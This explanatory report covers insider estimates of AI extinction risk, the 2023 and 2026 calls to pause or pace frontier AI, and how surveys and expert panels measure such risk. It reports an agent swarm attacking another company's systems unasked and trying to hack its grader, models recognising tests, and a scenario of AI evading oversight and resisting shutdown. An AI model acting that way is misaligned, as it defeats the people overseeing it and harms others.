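# Insider estimates of human extinction risk from AI and the 2026 call by AI leaders to slow capability progress

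## Background: the terms and the events of 2026

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI models. In 2026 the leading American ones were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. That September, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill every human being, and one of them put the chance above 10% within a decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed the call the same day.

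People had given similar warnings and proposed slowing down before. The debate is hard to follow partly because people use the same terms to mean different things. It also relies heavily on the testimony of insiders, meaning current or recent employees and executives of frontier AI companies.

### Terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would not be extinction, nor would a war that ended industrial civilisation but left some people alive.

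An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. It could happen without any deaths, for example if people lived on in comfort under AI systems that nobody could ever again overrule.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct the systems or shut them down. It comes in degrees and can be temporary, as when a program breaks out of its test environment for a weekend. The loss becomes existential only when nobody can ever reverse it.

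Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers shape a modern model's goals indirectly, by training the model, observing how it behaves and training it again. A model may therefore do well in every test and still have picked up goals somewhat different from the intended ones. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

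Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, as the stage before it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", a level still some way short of superintelligence.

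Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The worry is that if each generation shortens the work of making the next, capabilities may outrun developers' ability to examine what they have made. People use the term in a stronger and a weaker sense. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the term more loosely for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. He said this was already starting to happen across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The distinction matters because Amodei reported the weaker form in September and hoped in November to prevent the full form.

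The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is easily misread because people differ on what counts as doom. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Suppose two researchers both see a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 11% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. One could honestly give a p(doom) of 4% and the other 15%, even though they hold the same beliefs.

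*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Scribner lists Amodei at 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". These estimates are not directly comparable, even though the numbers are similar. Hubinger was speaking of one outcome within one decade, whereas Amodei's range covers a looser set of outcomes and, as Scribner gives it, has no end date.

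### Two routes to disaster

Scribner reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people using extremely powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it.

In misuse, an AI does what a user who wants to do harm asks of it. The system supplies knowledge and labour that would otherwise require a team of specialists, so more people could attempt attacks such as making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into the computers that run essential services. A model that simply obeys its user would help an attacker, so developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and watching for suspicious use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on those safeguards and on how developers test them.

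Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. In this scenario, an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers intended evades their oversight, copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down. It might then attack infrastructure or develop weapons. Recursive self-improvement would increase the danger, because a misaligned system could help build its more powerful successors before anyone understood them. Amodei thinks the outcome in this scenario depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something seems wrong.

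Scribner cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert review from early 2026, for the finding that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and getting into real-world systems. Some months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Amodei granted that the incident had hurt no one and had done minimal economic damage, but argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. People usually list cyberattacks under misuse, but this one had no human attacker behind it, which shows that the two routes can lead to the same act.

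### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Proposals to slow AI development include pacing, a pause and a ban. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development. Amodei stressed in September that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would instead take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Under a pause, developers stop training or developing more capable models for a time and then resume. A ban makes it illegal to build such models until lawmakers lift it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives an example of the harsher options, Senator Bernie Sanders's push to both force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

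Pacing and pausing AI development are different policies, and the choice between them is disputed. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A day later, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that has worked on plans for pacing, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and signal seriousness to China while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government proved determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, which would itself be a form of pacing.

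Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates the disagreement with a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, and Häggström wants to stop the car. After reading the November essay, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure for Amodei's proposal. The analogy assumes that the edge is near and that no other car is on the road. Amodei would dispute at least the second assumption.

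In practice, the terms "pause" and "slow" overlap. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models during that time. A temporary stop inside one company is a pause for the staff involved, but it may only slow the industry slightly.

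### The two statements of 2023

The first widely noticed call for a pause came in late March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among its founders, according to Fortune (2023), and Musk funded and advised it. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, about two weeks earlier. The signatories also wanted governments to create regulators dedicated to AI, write liability rules for harm that AI causes, and spend more public money on safety research.

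More than 1,000 people had signed by 29 March. Hendrix (2023) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signatories, along with Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI. Bengio's signature carried particular weight because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind these systems. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signing in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

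Some people thought the request was for a ban on AI. Within days, staff at the Future of Life Institute clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would apply only to models larger than GPT-4. Other research could continue, and people could keep using products already on the market.

The six months passed without a pause. That July, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, which later became SpaceXAI. In 2026, Amodei still thought that a pause had "made little sense" at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach developers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

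On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement, a single sentence. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measure and gave no probability, which made the sentence easy to sign for people who would never have backed a pause. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, also signed, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

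All four leaders who backed slower progress in September 2026 had therefore signed one of these texts in 2023. Musk signed the pause letter, and the other three signed the extinction statement. Berkowitz overlooks the pause letter in writing that Musk had pointedly stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

Governments began to address AI risk before companies took up the proposed pause. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. It is hard to say how much the one-sentence statement contributed to this, because the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas. Concern later declined. In January 2026, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described 2023 and 2024 as the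 peak of worry about AI risk, when some of the least sensible voices rose to the top and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Amodei thought a backlash was inevitable.

### The events of 2026

By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. He attributed his change of position to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff across the industry had already moved in the same direction. Their July letter continued to gain signatures after publication, rising from 1,134 on 28 July to more than 1,300 by Nolan's later count. The main events are listed below.

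- **July 2026:** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development; the letter was public by 28 July, the date of Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and colleagues still at the company agreed.
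- **12 September 2026:** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and by 7 p.m. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had each endorsed it on social media.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei published a second essay, which outlined possible legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

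## What people inside AI companies have said about extinction

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He did most of that work at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, and stayed for four months. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned.

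CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon's main charge was that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also said that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

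Coxon said that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said staff at Anthropic understand the stakes, but expect nobody else to act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He thought a private company should not launch such a gamble. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible, but he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Preventing one, he said, might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

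Coxon accused neither company of a specific breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race would later cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not regard the systems of 2026 as an immediate threat to civilisation. The thread contained no probability, and a person could honestly say "could kill us all" whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

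Coxon knew some of this first-hand. He told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Coxon was also in a position to know how colleagues talked. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the extinction scenario but credits Coxon with showing what people at the two companies think. Marcus believes those views are common there, though presumably not universal. Other parts of the thread were forecasts, such as the claim that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything".

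Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that outsiders cannot check what executives say in private, and the contrast between the two companies is Coxon's own interpretation. The contrast also fits awkwardly with his broader claim, because if many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, then "the people building AI" do not all hold the belief he ascribed to them, or do not hold it very firmly.

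Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He still held equity in OpenAI. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and the post in which Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 had about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. It was more unusual that people still employed at the companies publicly agreed with him.

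### Replies from staff

Hubinger replied within about an hour and a half that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Hubinger's "the next decade" runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's "the end of the decade" was only about four years away. VandeHei and Allen do not distinguish between these periods when they summarise the Anthropic researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

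City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His estimate therefore depends on how likely such a system is to appear by 2036 and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. If he put the first probability at 50%, for example, the second would have to exceed 20% for the combined risk to exceed 10%. He did not publish that breakdown, so a critic cannot tell which probability to dispute. His remark about the missing plan is easier to assess, since he leads the team that works on the problem.

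In his own thread, posted in a personal capacity, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no figure for the risk. Nolan reports that Marks said companies build the technology anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

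Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further posts from the same days:

- **Anna Wang**, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who had previously worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Wang saw no viable scientific plan yet for dealing with the risks of recursively self-improving AI.
- **Alex Turner**, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Turner's job there had been to think about how to stop that.
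- **Drake Thomas**, also on Anthropic's technical staff, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of getting through alive, and expected that many colleagues across the industry would do the same.
- **Jason Wolfe**, on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote: "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". Wolfe nevertheless called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

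Thomas's offer conveys strong feeling but hardly narrows down a probability, since strictly it implies only that Thomas thinks there is at least a 1% chance of not getting through. Wolfe's answer shows that someone can be badly frightened by AI without having any estimate of extinction risk.

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a project called frominside.ai. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report of 29 September in the Jerusalem Post, describes several of them. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, declined to make a prediction, saying it was "anybody's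 guess" whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job "or maybe all dead".

The videos confirm that staff at companies other than Anthropic were also worried. They don't show how common the worry was, because the project exists to let worried people address the public, and staff who were not worried had no reason to take part.

Anthropic gave no probability as a company. A spokesperson told City AM that it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Later that month, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in a formal disclosure, before its first public sale of shares, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The word "could" again leaves the likelihood open.

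### What executives and directors have said

Scribner lists a range of 10% to 25% for Amodei. In 2025, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have quoted only the top of his range. Neither estimate was worded as a chance of extinction specifically.

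Axios also reports that Musk "has put the risk as high as 20%", but gives no date or direct quotation. The wording suggests that he has given lower figures at other times, and it is unclear what "the risk" covers.

News reports can attach the same probability to different events. Axios reports that Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg gives the same range as Hinton's odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe". Hinton left Google in 2023 and is no longer an insider, but anyone reading executives' figures second-hand faces the same problem. On 9 September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction.

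Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee that same day. If superintelligence is built before alignment becomes more robust, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could die if that happened. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, also quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no percentage for either statement.

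Altman's public position has moved back and forth. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, also grades AI companies on how openly they discuss extreme risks. Its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (November 2025) records that in 2023 Altman urged American lawmakers to introduce federal licensing and external audits. By 2025 he sounded more optimistic and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In September 2026, days before Coxon resigned, he and other OpenAI leaders warned of a scary, uncontrollable phase, according to VandeHei and Allen. None of these accounts attributes a percentage estimate to him.

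Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Axios gives no figure for him, though it does for Musk and Amodei. An earlier edition of the institute's review, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025), found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not.

There is even less evidence about views at Meta and the Chinese developers. Zeteo's insiders came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and those in the Palisade videos that Reuters described came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the July 2025 review, the leaders of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, did not discuss extreme risks at all. The reviewers noted that the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to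 talk to the media without approval. The leaders' silence is therefore weak evidence about what DeepSeek's staff believe.

### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the main statements, including those without a number.

| Speaker | Role | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | More than 10% |
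| Neel Nanda, 2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No end date | None | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Chief executive, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No end date | None | 25% |
| Dario Amodei, in Scribner's list | Chief executive, Anthropic | "A catastrophic outcome" | No end date | None | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk, in Axios's account | Head of SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | "The risk" | No end date | None | As high as 20% |
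| Paul Christiano, 2026 | Board member, OpenAI | Permanent loss of control | No end date | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | None; he "expects" it |
| Samuel Marks, 2026 | Safety team lead, Anthropic | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Next few years | None | None; it "could" happen |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Former researcher, Anthropic and OpenAI | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | None; it "could" happen |
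| Jason Wolfe, 2026 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Literal extinction | No end date | None | None; does not know |

Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are the most directly comparable, because both men were speaking of extinction and neither attached a condition. Only Hubinger gave a deadline, but removing it cannot lower the probability, so he must also put the eventual chance of extinction above 10%. Because each gave only a minimum, it is unclear which of them is more worried. Someone who believed 12% and someone who believed 60% could both truthfully say "more than 10%".

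Amodei's 25% covers other outcomes as well as extinction, so his probability of extinction is at most 25%. Hubinger, his head of alignment science, gave a minimum, so the two figures don't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely, or whether they agree. Musk's figure is even harder to compare because both the event it refers to and the date of the estimate are uncertain.

Christiano's forecast applies only if some company builds superintelligence without better alignment, so comparing it with the others requires an estimate of how likely that is. If "I expect" means 80% and there is a 50% chance that a company does this, the overall chance of permanently losing control in this way is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the chance that a company does this is only 10%, the overall chance is 8%. Both results are probabilities of losing control. The chance of extinction would have to be estimated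 separately, since Christiano said only that most people "could" die.

Only two people in the table gave a number for extinction itself, and both gave a lower bound. It would therefore be a mistake to average the table or to say that insiders put the risk of extinction at "10% to 25%".

### How widespread the belief is

A handful of named people have given their own views, and several also made claims about their colleagues. Coxon wrote of "the people building AI", Hubinger of "we", Marks of "AI developers", Turner of "many researchers" and Wang of "my peers". These claims cover many more people than a personal estimate does, but none of the speakers described counting how many colleagues agreed. People tend to be most familiar with colleagues who resemble them, and Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Turner all worked on safety. Coxon is a partial exception, since his job was to help make models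 more capable.

The testimony is also uneven between companies. There is most about Anthropic, where a departing researcher and several current ones described the belief as common. Wang's and Turner's statements suggest something similar about Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, individuals such as Wolfe and Ceron Uribe are worried, but Coxon says many people there have not absorbed what is at stake. None of these speakers described opinion at Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese companies.

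VandeHei and Allen wrote that they had been talking for months with "dozens of people" inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who had sounded increasingly spooked. These conversations predate Coxon's thread, so the people were not merely echoing it. But the reporters' impression comes only from those who were willing to talk to them.

The speed with which staff agreed in September is weaker evidence than it looks. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. It can also make agreement look much wider than it is, because people who share the view speak up, while people who don't may see little to gain from saying so under a post with 100 million views.

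The nearest thing to a count of staff is the list of signatories to the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 28 July it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter asks for tools to pace AI development, which someone could want while thinking extinction very unlikely. Surveys of AI researchers, such as the one reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), draw on a different population from company staff.

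No representative survey of frontier AI company staff on extinction appears to exist, so the share who believe AI could kill everyone is unknown, as is the share who would put the chance above 10%. A company could find out by asking a random sample of its staff one precisely worded question and letting them answer anonymously.

Such a survey could also test Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. If it does, one explanation is that senior people know more about what the models can do. Another is specific to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded of the two. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to join Anthropic early, and early recruits have had the most time to become senior.

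## How estimates of extinction risk are gathered

There is no representative survey of company staff, so anyone who wants more than scattered quotations has to look at other groups and how researchers questioned them. Estimates reach the public in four main ways. People state a number in an interview or a post. Organisations send a questionnaire to thousands of researchers, question a smaller panel repeatedly, or run a forecasting tournament in which participants argue and revise their answers. The estimates are often for events much milder than extinction.

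### Remarks in public

People who post a probability on social media are self-selected, and they decide for themselves what question to answer. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two figures well above Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

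People who give an estimate of extinction risk rarely explain how they reached it. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

Journalists also select which estimates to report. They have little reason to print an estimate of 0.1%, whereas Scribner's list includes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Public estimates can also influence one another. Nanda's "10% or more" and Hinton's comment that 10% was reasonable both became public after Hubinger's figure had made headlines. All three may have reached 10% separately, but it would be rash to treat their estimates as independent.

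### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, the organisers set the question and decide whom to invite. In the most recent survey, which Sandle reported on 7 November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like a signature on the July letter, that answer expresses a policy preference rather than a probability of extinction. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that may have very different levels of support.

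Researchers seemed less uneasy a year and a half earlier. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten AI researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, drew on a University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Opinion may well have shifted since, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much, because someone can reject development "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the current speed.

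Surveys of other groups mostly ask about attitudes too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% of American adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security professionals for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), with support from the Future of Life Institute. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The sample was small, at 111 people, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Each answer also depends on both how much risk a person sees and how much they would accept, so two people who both see a 5% risk will answer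 differently if one would accept 10% and the other only 1%.

The main source of numerical estimates of extinction risk from a large number of AI researchers is still a survey from the autumn of 2023. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, invited people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 took part. For some questions, randomly chosen groups of respondents answered different versions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the main version of the extinction question, which concerned the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

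| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third event is a special case of the first, since people could also cause extinction by using AI as a weapon. It therefore cannot be more likely than the first, yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Separate groups answered the two versions, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control gave respondents a concrete story, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

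AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence existed, meaning machines that outperform people at every task without help. Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This format may discourage high answers, because every point given to the worst outcome has to come from one of the other four. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

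None of these questions is about extinction alone, so a respondent who answered 5% may have put the chance that literally everyone dies much lower.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, an AI researcher, objects that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually be built, an assumption not all AI researchers accept. Almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. The objection is reasonable for the five-outcome question, because its answers depend on that assumption and headlines tend to leave it out. It is weaker for the questions in the table, because a respondent who doubted that such AI would ever exist could have given a low number.

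Researchers have since asked AI models the AI Impacts question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 241 models answered it five times each. Their typical estimate was about 10%, twice the median of the AI researchers surveyed. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate but widened the uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The result is weak evidence about the risk itself because models learn from human writing, which includes many articles about these surveys.

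### Expert panels

Panels are smaller than mass surveys, but the organisers can define events carefully and return to the same people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a panel that researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The study had three rounds and 272 participants, who rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. University of Queensland (2026) describes them as AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community.

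The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) says a catastrophic outcome meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2025, about a fifth of the $100 billion threshold.

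Scribner nonetheless included a chart of these figures in an article about how AI could kill everyone. A reader could easily mistake 21.5% for a probability of doom, when it mostly reflects much smaller disasters. Adding the figures together would also be a mistake because the categories overlap. Weapons development and cyber offences, for example, fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and the category with 21%. The experts made all of these estimates for a scenario in which companies and governments stay on their current course, and MIT Sloan notes that they also assessed each risk under a second scenario.

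A Delphi study also tends to produce agreement. Seeing what the group thinks can correct a participant's misunderstanding, but it can equally lead someone with an unusual but well-founded estimate to move towards the group's mistaken view.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits more broadly for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and influential policy experts among the panel's members. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP's "median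 expert" is therefore a median across several professions, and in that wave more than half of the experts were economists or policy researchers.

The most relevant round took place between 19 May and 10 June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

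| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become that large. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws.

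Hubinger's estimate looks very high next to these answers. Extinction would kill more than 10% of people, so a chance of extinction above 10% by 2036 implies at least as high a chance of the panel's catastrophe. Hubinger's minimum is more than double the median expert's estimate for 2050, even in the rapid scenario. These results include no question on extinction itself, for which the panel's median would presumably be lower still.

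The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The experts' estimates for 2050 range from 1% to 62%, depending on how large the harm must be and how quickly AI improves, so a headline that "experts fear an AI disaster" could refer to either figure.

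A median does not show how much the panel's members differ. According to the panel's white paper, about half of the variation in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from the uncertainty each expert expresses. Another expert could therefore give a markedly different answer.

Errors can also occur when organisers report the results. *Introducing LEAP* initially stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panelists had actually predicted how fellow panelists would later vote on which scenario best matched reality. A panelist who was almost certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of fellow panelists to judge it rapid. The institute corrected the text after a reader pointed out the problem.

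### The 2022 forecasting tournament

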